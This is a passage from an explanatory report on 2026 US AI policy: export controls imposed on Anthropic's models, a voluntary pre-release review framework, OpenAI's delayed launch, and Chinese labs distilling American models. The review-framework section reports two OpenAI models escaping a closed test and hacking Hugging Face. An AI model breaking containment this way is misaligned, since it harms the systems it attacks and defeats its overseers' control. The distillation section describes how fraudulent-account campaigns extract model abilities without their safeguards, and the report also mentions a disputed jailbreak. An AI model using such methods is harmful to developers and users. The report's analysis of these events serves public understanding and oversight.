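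Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Those services would want a model that helps them break into computers, and Mayer Brown accepts that the concern has a factual basis. But Lutnick's order is hard to justify under this section because it covered the whole world, including people with no connection to those services.

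BIS's best reply is that an intelligence service can easily open an account through a front company in Lisbon. BIS used similar reasoning in 2025 to justify a worldwide license requirement for model weights, which thieves can copy and send anywhere. But an intelligence service could use a front company to access almost any online service, so this argument would remove the geographic limit from a regulation about particular countries. Mayer Brown calls the use of these grounds for a worldwide requirement "without precedent".

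Both provisions also apply only if Anthropic's models are controlled items under the EAR and letting someone use them counts as an export or transfer.

### Are the models "technology"?

ECRA defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of something else, and the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary". A blueprint for a jet engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. Lutnick did not say in his letter what Fable and Mythos were needed to develop, produce or use.

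The weights fit this definition more easily than any other part of a model. BIS had already listed them under 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology, but in the same rule it described AI models as "software programs". The difference matters for foreign nationals in the United States because a deemed export is a release of technology or source code. If a trained model is just finished software, it contains neither, and its users don't receive a copy in any case.

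Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests that some of a model's answers could legally count as "technology". An explanation of how to develop a controlled hacking tool might qualify, for example, but a summary of a lease would not. This theory supports blocking certain answers, but the government would need a further argument to block every foreign user. It could argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, but its legal case would then depend on the disputed jailbreak.

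The EAR's definition of technology contains the word "models", but Mayer Brown traces the wording back to at least 1996, too early to refer to a system like Fable, so it helps the government very little.

### Is access an export?

BIS's advisory opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also bear on this question. According to Mayer Brown, companies widely relied on them, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. By the opinions' reasoning, Anthropic exports nothing when a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable to summarize a deposition, because the lawyer receives no technology or source code.

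BIS can change its advisory opinions, since they aren't statutes. It also has a fair argument that models differ from other software. The maker of an accounting program knows roughly what customers will get from it, while a model can write out technical knowledge that no one at the company deliberately put there. That is a good reason to reconsider the old opinions in public, but a weaker reason to reverse them suddenly in a private letter to one company, especially since other cloud businesses couldn't tell whether the new view applied to them. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export law, aimed at the "mere usage" of models.

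Congress has been considering whether to give BIS this power explicitly. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to items under US jurisdiction. The official summary, reproduced in Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, defines remote access as access by a foreign person through a network connection such as the internet. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, and all the votes against it came from Republicans, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026).

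Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as evidence that BIS lacked this power in June. It is good evidence of what the House believed in January but weaker evidence of what Congress meant in 2018, because lawmakers sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt. The Senate sent it to the Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still listed it there in August. As McGuire described it, the remote-access provision in the December defense bill concerns chips, so it might not settle the question about models even if it becomes law.

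BIS's November 2026 rule is also somewhat at odds with the June order. To stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad, BIS took the more cautious legal route of requiring licenses for supplying the chips to data centers. If it had been confident that remote access was already an export, it could have controlled the renting directly. It may have had practical reasons not to, since hardware suppliers are easier to find and punish.

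Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the problem is more basic than any one definition, because developers export access to a model rather than the model itself. A government that wants to control this access has to rely on the developer to monitor its users and judge their intent.

### Who needs a license under each kind of control

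A control on access can affect most of a company's customers, while a control on weights affects relatively few people because developers of closed models give copies to hardly anyone. The table compares a simple license requirement for weights, with no exceptions, with the wording of the June 12 letter, on the assumption that the government is right that access counts as an export.

| Situation | Control on weights only | June 12 letter |
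|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the weights to a server in Ireland | license | license |
| A French company uses Fable 5 online | no license | license |
| A German student in Ohio uses Fable 5 | no license | license |
| A US citizen uses Fable 5 in Ohio | no license | no license |
| A US citizen uses Fable 5 in Paris | no license | license |
| A foreign researcher at Anthropic in San Francisco handles the weights | license | license |
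| A foreign salesperson at Anthropic in San Francisco only uses the model | no license | license |

Lutnick's order covered exports "to any destination worldwide" as well as releases to foreign persons, so an American in Paris needs a license. Anthropic's public description mentioned only foreign nationals.

The two controls also guard against different dangers. A government can't recover stolen weights, so there is a strong case for requiring permission before weights leave the country. Access is easier to reverse because the developer can close an account or improve a filter. Those steps don't undo an attack already planned with the model's help, but they give officials options other than a worldwide ban.

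Both controls affect an AI company's foreign employees because of the deemed export rule. If weights are controlled technology, letting a Canadian engineer open the files in San Francisco counts as an export to Canada. If access is controlled, so does letting her type a question to the model. Rozenshtein warns that this can shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government, and that over time it would make recruiting abroad harder for American companies.

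The June 26 letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, but Mayer Brown notes that it did not address Fable 5. On that wording, the Canadian engineer could again work on Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, but for four more days she still needed a license to work on Fable, whose safeguards Anthropic was trying to repair.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

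Anthropic is the only AI developer known to have received such an order. Rozenshtein wrote on June 15 that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. The four House members asked the department whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard.

Anthropic's history with the government makes retaliation plausible. The Pentagon had already designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, saying that "every passing day proves" he had been right to remove Anthropic. When Judge Rita Lin struck down one version of that designation in August, she wrote that an "empty invocation of national security" did not entitle the government to punish Anthropic, Axios reported. But her ruling concerned the company's dispute with the Pentagon, and Hegseth's comment is not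 evidence that he had any part in the June order, which came from the Commerce Department.

The government also had reasons to look at Anthropic first. Amazon's report was about Anthropic's model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If Sacks is right that the company refused to fix or withdraw Fable, that refusal would explain why it received an order and its competitors did not. Anthropic did not mention a request to fix or withdraw Fable in its June 12 statement, and the House members wanted to know whether officials had made one.

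The most useful comparison is OpenAI, which gave its new GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners on June 26, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. Mayer Brown quotes a developer, evidently OpenAI, saying it limited the release at the government's request as a "short-term step". So the government also sought limits on a competitor's model, but it got them by asking before the model was widely available, without a legal order.

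This weakens the claim that officials were worried only about Anthropic. It doesn't show whether they would have threatened OpenAI with penalties as quickly if it had refused. In the Pentagon case, Lin could read an official memorandum containing complaints about Anthropic's behavior in the press. No similar document about the June order has become public. The government clearly treated Anthropic more harshly, and a failed negotiation explains that at least as well as revenge does, but there is little evidence for either explanation.

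### A decision without interagency review

The State, Defense and Energy Departments, which help review license applications, did not have to approve the order against Anthropic. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July, Kessler confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said that an is-informed letter does not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the jailbreak with the White House. Kessler would not confirm it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the government had evaluated the risks itself. When pressed on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He did not make clear who had concluded that the danger justified a worldwide order, or on what evidence.

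A review by the other departments might have caught some of the practical problems, although it would have taken time and officials believed the threat was urgent. The Pentagon's National Security Agency, for example, had reportedly begun using an earlier Mythos model and would have known something about its abilities. Reviewers might also have asked how Anthropic could check its users' nationalities on a Friday evening.

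Kessler also made clear that BIS could use the same power again. Representative Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate with the voluntary process in Trump's executive order of June 2. Kessler replied that developers had now seen that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if they skip that process. This makes the process less voluntary than it looks, since a company that declines to take part has to consider the risk of an order like the one against Anthropic.

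Anthropic does not object in principle to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to be able to block models that outside testing showed to be too dangerous, with protections against arbitrary decisions. The company complained that the June order did not follow a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

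BIS has a more public tool for cases like this. Mayer Brown suggests 0Y521, a control-list category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry. BIS could describe the abilities that cause concern and apply the control to every developer whose models have them. Companies could then at least find out in advance whether a new model needs a license.

### Legion's lawsuit

Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, sued the government in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The company had used Fable 5 to build and run its platform, and it has employees in Canada.

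Legion argued that the order went beyond what ECRA and other laws allow and that it had a contractual right to use the model, according to the complaint quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). It asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. As a customer, Legion had less to lose from a lawsuit than a company that depends on BIS for licenses. ECRA's limits on judicial review were still an obstacle, though a claim that officials exceeded their legal powers is more likely to overcome them than a claim that officials used those powers badly.

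The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the judge with nothing to cancel. Courts usually dismiss a case at that point. They sometimes make an exception when the government could repeat an action that is too brief for a court to review in time, and this order lasted only eighteen days. Legion would also have to show that it is reasonably likely to lose access again. Kessler's testimony supports that slightly, but the next order might concern a model that Legion doesn't use. No ruling in the case appears to have been reported, so no court has decided whether access to a model is an export.

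## Government review of models before release

Ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, President Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Participation is voluntary. But later that month OpenAI held back the general release of a model at the government's request, and in August the White House finished detailed rules for the reviews and declined to publish them. Critics on the left and the right say developers now need permission in practice.

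### What the June order set up

Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer systems. It requires agencies to protect their own networks and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The review of new models serves the same purpose. If defenders get a model a few weeks before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can use it to find them.

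The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for advanced cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials, but the order's wording leaves unclear whether that means setting the threshold, applying it to each model, or both.

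A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The partners would then use the model to look for flaws in their own software. The order doesn't limit how long they can have the model before the public does, so the total delay could be longer than 30 days. The law firm A&O Shearman points out that the order also has no criteria for choosing the partners.

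The order states that nothing in its section on these reviews authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only that section, and another provision preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those laws, the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), when it restricted Anthropic's models. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a company that thought an official had leaked its secrets would have to sue under a separate agreement or law.

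### The earlier testing agreements

The government was already testing some models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, early access to their models since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to provide unreleased models for national security tests. By June 24, the White House was publicly pressing Meta to submit its models too, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

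The June order doesn't mention CAISI. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI. A department spokesperson declined to answer Axios's questions about the omission. CAISI may have been left out because the NSA knows more about how foreign governments break into computers, and much of that knowledge is secret. But CAISI had about two years' experience testing developers' models, and Commerce still relied on it during the dispute over Anthropic's safeguards.

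The order doesn't cancel the CAISI agreements or explain how the two processes relate. A developer might have to send the same model to both offices. The agreements let officials find out what a model can do, while the order adds a formal designation and gives the government a role in choosing the first customers.

### OpenAI's 13-day wait

OpenAI went through something like this process before the government had finished designing it. On June 26, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to what it called "a small group of trusted partners". It had already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. It said it was limiting the launch at their request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from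 the Center for American Progress, quotes both statements.

Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the partners as a small set of US companies. It is less clear who approved them. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent officials a list. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration had approved the partners, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the government vetted them. If officials could reject a partner, they were deciding which companies could buy a commercial product. The PYMNTS and Stratfor accounts suggest that they could, but OpenAI's statement does not confirm it.

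According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9 (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*), ending a limited stage that had lasted 13 days.

| | The June 2 order | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision that the model is covered | by the NSA director, using a benchmark due by August 1 | the launch came before the benchmark was due |
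| Government access before partners | up to 30 days | some access, for a period OpenAI's statement doesn't give |
| Choice of partners | developer and government together | names shared with the government, which reportedly approved them |
| Partners' head start over the public | no limit | 13 days |

The thirteen-day delay was modest, and OpenAI's customers didn't lose a model they were already using, as Anthropic's did. But OpenAI named no test in its statement that GPT-5.6 had to pass before a wider release. Without a stated test, a company can't predict whether it will wait two weeks or two months, and outsiders have no way to judge whether the delay improved safety.

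Forlini reports that Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July. By the time the framework was ready, the administration had therefore handled new models from three leading developers, each differently.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time, but it wouldn't describe the contents or say when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to industry the next day. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those present. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) adds Google and cites a source who said only a handful of companies were in the room.

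Companies had seen an earlier draft and sent back changes. But at the August meeting, officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so participants have had to rely largely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026).

What the public knows of the contents comes mostly from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4 reported these terms:

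- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access is limited.
- Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.
- Companies should submit models that are as close to release as possible.

The order bases coverage on cyber capabilities alone, whereas the "national security risks" in the definition could also include, for example, help with making biological weapons. The framework apparently doesn't define that term or "state-of-the-art". One of Axios' sources summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

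Asking for nearly finished models saves officials from testing versions that the developer will soon replace, but it also means the review starts late. In July, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions in about five days, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. At least one of the models was unreleased, Nolan notes, so a review shortly before launch would have come too late. The limit on employees' access could reduce this kind of risk, but only during the review. Axios found that the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

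### Why open models are exempt

The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose weights are published, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. According to Mitchell, officials told companies in August that the framework might later cover open-weight models.

One explanation is that the framework depends on cooperation, which the US government can't expect from Chinese developers. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two leading Chinese open models. A source in the same article said that companies take part to stay in the government's "good graces", and that China doesn't care about that. This explains why the framework doesn't reach Chinese models, but an American developer could volunteer an open model as easily as a closed one.

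Nvidia, a major American developer of open models, may have influenced the decision. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the August meeting, and Nvidia staff attended the presentation, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). These contacts don't show that Huang asked for the exemption or brought it about.

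The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds. No one can recall published weights, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The best argument for the exemption is that reviewing American open models would slow American companies, while attackers could still use the many models that Chinese developers publish freely. That argument is weaker if an American open model is clearly better at hacking than any Chinese one.

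Some developers of open models don't welcome the exemption. Nolan reports that they worry customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

### From secret rules to outside auditors

According to Mitchell, the administration has defended the secrecy by saying that the document affects national security and will keep changing. Semafor reported that officials had told companies they would hold a public event for the framework in August. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish it. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act. The document was still private in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that outsiders couldn't settle,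 including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

By then, the White House had begun a separate effort that relies on auditors. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. Its title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a board committee study the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a statement that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

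Five days later, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead an AI task force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", answers to the President and his chief of staff. Its members include Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum against Anthropic.

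The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | set up a safety monitoring team, hired an outside auditor and announced a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | adopted minimum internal standards for the controls, and if possible held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

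Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord. The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but Stan notes that the accord remains voluntary and that no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could therefore meet every date in the table before its auditor has examined any models.

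The accord does not replace the June order. An auditor hired by OpenAI would check whether OpenAI follows its own controls, while the NSA's benchmark measures how dangerous a model is regardless of those controls. The accord also gives the government no say over who gets a model first.

### The autumn releases

Astra, which OpenAI had released by September 9, was the first major test of the finished framework. Axios describes Astra as the first model to reach OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. If the NSA's benchmark measures anything similar, the model should have been a strong candidate for review.

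It is much harder to establish how the government handled Astra's release than how it handled GPT-5.6, because OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 restriction itself. Five weeks after the August meeting, Axios reported in its article on Astra and the Hugging Face breach that companies still had questions about how to approach the government and who would review their models. Officials may therefore have settled Astra's release through direct talks, as they had in June.

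The public also can't tell whether officials reviewed later releases that autumn, because the benchmark is classified and the order doesn't require anyone to announce that a model is covered. If a developer launches a model on schedule, officials may have reviewed it quickly or decided it wasn't covered, or the developer may never have submitted it. A launch on schedule is therefore equally weak evidence for the framework working and for companies ignoring it.

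### Is this licensing in practice?

A license requirement normally makes it illegal to sell something without permission, and the June order does not do that. Just Security argues that Trump couldn't have created such a requirement by executive order, because he would have needed authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block any attempt without it.

Critics focus on what a company expects to happen if it refuses. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, notes that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to shut down two models. It calls the treatment of Anthropic an "implicit threat" to later releases. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation predicted when Trump signed the order that it would become an involuntary approval system, and said in late June that this had happened. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026)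 more mildly described the order as "voluntary in form" with significant government machinery behind it.

In July, export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler issued a warning to developers who skip the voluntary process. That warning supports the critics better than the timing of OpenAI's decision does, because OpenAI had been giving the government early access to its models since 2024, before anyone threatened it, and might have accepted a short delay anyway.

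The legal safeguard that Just Security describes also works poorly against an informal request. A court can strike down a permit requirement, but when a company agrees to wait, there is no official decision to challenge. An informal system can therefore be harder to restrain than a licensing system, in which an agency usually has to state its criteria and explain a refusal. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the result an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding what the government approves.

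The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could abuse early access for political ends, for example by giving the Republican National Committee a powerful model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, and the order links trusted partners to the security of critical infrastructure. But with no published criteria or list of partners, outsiders would struggle to detect such abuse.

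The criticism that the framework amounts to licensing applies most strongly to the largest American developers of closed models. They have the most to lose from an export order, and officials have decided when a model could return or launch at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The criticism is less convincing for developers of open models, because the framework exempts them, and it may not apply at all to companies with weaker models.

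### Speed, secrecy and cooperation

The administration's supporters can point out that it chose a light form of review. An earlier draft of the order gave officials 90 days, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Trump canceled a signing event in May because he disliked the text, and told reporters he didn't want to "get in the way" of the US lead over China, Newsday reported.

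If an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese competitor, a 90-day review before release could use up the whole lead, and a 30-day review a third of it. A review delays the release less if it overlaps with the developer's own final tests, but the reported terms make that difficult because they call for a nearly finished model and then limit employees' access to it. Stratfor thinks that limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models abroad.

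There are reasonable arguments for keeping the threshold secret. Publishing the test would reveal to hostile governments which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous, and perhaps what its own experts can already do. Developers could also train a model to score just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed chips to stay under the limits in export rules. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers, so a company could still learn how its own model was assessed.

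These reasons apply to the test questions and the threshold, but not to the rules on who reviews a model, how long they have and how they choose early users. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Semafor also reported concerns in the industry that companies the White House didn't brief may not participate because they don't know what they would be agreeing to.

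The James Madison Institute argues that the government can get the tests it needs through voluntary cooperation with CAISI, and that coercion would risk "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions". The record since 2024 supports the first claim, as five companies agreed to give CAISI early access, the first two without the threat of an export order. But voluntary testing gives the government few options when a company releases a model despite a warning. By David Sacks' account, this is roughly what happened with Fable 5, and officials turned to export law.

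### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put federal oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who cosponsored it, argued that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan. Under the June order, the director of the NSA, an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, makes the central decision.

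Moving the decision to a civilian regulator would matter most for accountability, because civilian regulators usually publish their rules, ask for comments and defend their decisions in court. Congress can exempt them from these requirements, however, as it largely did for export controls in ECRA. Changing the agency would achieve little if the bill allowed the same secrecy.

A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help. Testing whether a model can break into a well-defended network takes people who know how to break into one, and some of what they know is classified. The NSA can run the tests while a civilian official decides what to do about the results. That official could also consider dangers outside the NSA's specialty.

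The Center for American Progress calls the FRONTIER Act and another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, "early attempts" to deal with these problems. Its own proposal would let the executive branch temporarily restrict a dangerous model, as long as officials disclosed the restriction and the developer could challenge it in court. Congress might also be able to overrule the restriction. The proposal would give the government a mandatory power that the June order disclaims. But a developer whose model was restricted would know which law applied, what officials had to show and where to appeal. None of this was clear to OpenAI when it limited GPT-5.6.

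## Distillation and company bans on Chinese customers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights or the chips that trained it. In a process called distillation, the competitor sends the model millions of requests and trains its own model on the answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and then the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, through accounts that hid who was using them.

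### What a distiller collects

A laboratory that wants its model to write better code could send 100,000 programming problems to Claude, save the solutions and train its own model, the "student", to reproduce them. The student never receives the weights of Claude, the "teacher". *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) points out that a distiller can use all its requests to target one valuable ability.

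A laboratory can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. A teacher that scores those attempts reliably is useful even if the student is never trained on the teacher's own answers.

A teacher model's reasoning is often more useful to a student model than the final answer, because it shows the steps that lead to the answer. Developers therefore hide the full reasoning or replace it with a summary, but this helps only partly. *The Distillation Game* (2026) found that student models still gained significant ability in experiments with summaries from commercial models.

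Distillation through an API also has limits. In the original technique, the student learns the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next word. API customers usually see only the word the teacher chose, so they have to learn from the output alone, as *DistillGuard* (2026) notes.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger obstacle. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains that a student model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's answers, and that generating those attempts takes most of the computing. He adds that training on a particular teacher model's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. A distiller therefore still needs chips and skilled staff.

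The teacher's safeguards may not carry over either. A distiller collects useful answers and has little reason to keep the refusals.

### The accusations against Chinese labs

OpenAI wrote to the House Select Committee on China on February 12, 2026. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had reached its models through "obfuscated third-party routers", and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. Taipei Times (2026) reported that OpenAI called this an effort to "free-ride" on American work.

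Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it made a larger accusation against Alibaba in a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026).

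| Company | Exchanges alleged | Accounts alleged | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | part of the 24,000 | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | part of the 24,000 | tool use, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | part of the 24,000 | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | about 25,000 | advanced abilities for its Qwen models |

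The Alibaba campaign allegedly ran from April 22 to June 5, averaging about 640,000 exchanges a day but only 26 per account. A busy programmer might send that many, so a limit on each account would not have caught it. Anthropic instead looks for thousands of accounts that send similar prompts or share payment methods or timing. Anthropic says the laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

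Anthropic says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says it caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. These details make the accusations more credible than a total alone would, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs.

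On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies listed the American models each company had targeted. They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost left out the cost of data it got through distillation. The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026).

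DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. In April, China's embassy called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander" (PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*). In September, two Chinese ministries gave different answers on the same day. The Foreign Ministry credited the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance". The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless but also defended distillation as a common way for models to learn from one another. It threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue as a pretext (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The Commerce Ministry's defense of distillation is stronger than the Foreign Ministry's claim of self-reliance, but it doesn't address the fraudulent accounts.

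### How much of China's progress it explains

Lambert assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's developers used 20 billion tokens to train it on example answers, so that much data could have made a real difference at that stage. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to less than 4 billion tokens, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek is the company Americans most associate with distillation, but in Anthropic's account it got the least from Claude, though it may have taken more from other models.

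Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on July 16, 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), is a harder case. Six days later, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Johnson (2026) noted in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* that Kratsios gave no evidence.

The dates limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Customers could use Fable from June 9 to June 12 and again from July 1, about 18 days in total before Moonshot announced K3. At the pace alleged against Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected 11 or 12 million exchanges in that time, which could have improved a nearly finished model but would hardly be enough to build one of that size. Moonshot may have learned more from older models, since the agencies say it took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT starting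 in mid-2025.

Independent results also suggest that Moonshot did more than copy. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution wrote that K3 "proves that Chinese AI capabilities are real" (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*). The Information reported that K3 also topped a coding leaderboard, ahead of both American models. But a high score doesn't rule out distillation. Lambert points out that a student model can outperform its teacher, and thinks this happened at Anthropic when a smaller Claude model, trained partly on a larger one's outputs, became the company's best.

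Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation (The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026)). The evidence is thin because it comes from a single anonymous source, and the company also faced new limits on computing. Still, the delay of a flagship model suggests that distillation is more than a convenience.

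The three agencies went much further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop. That claim goes beyond the public evidence. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, an advocate of sanctions concedes that, as of spring, the record did not show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Distillation probably speeds up the last stages of training, above all for coding and tool use, where Claude was strongest. It explains much less about how these companies train very large models.

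### Anthropic's ownership rule

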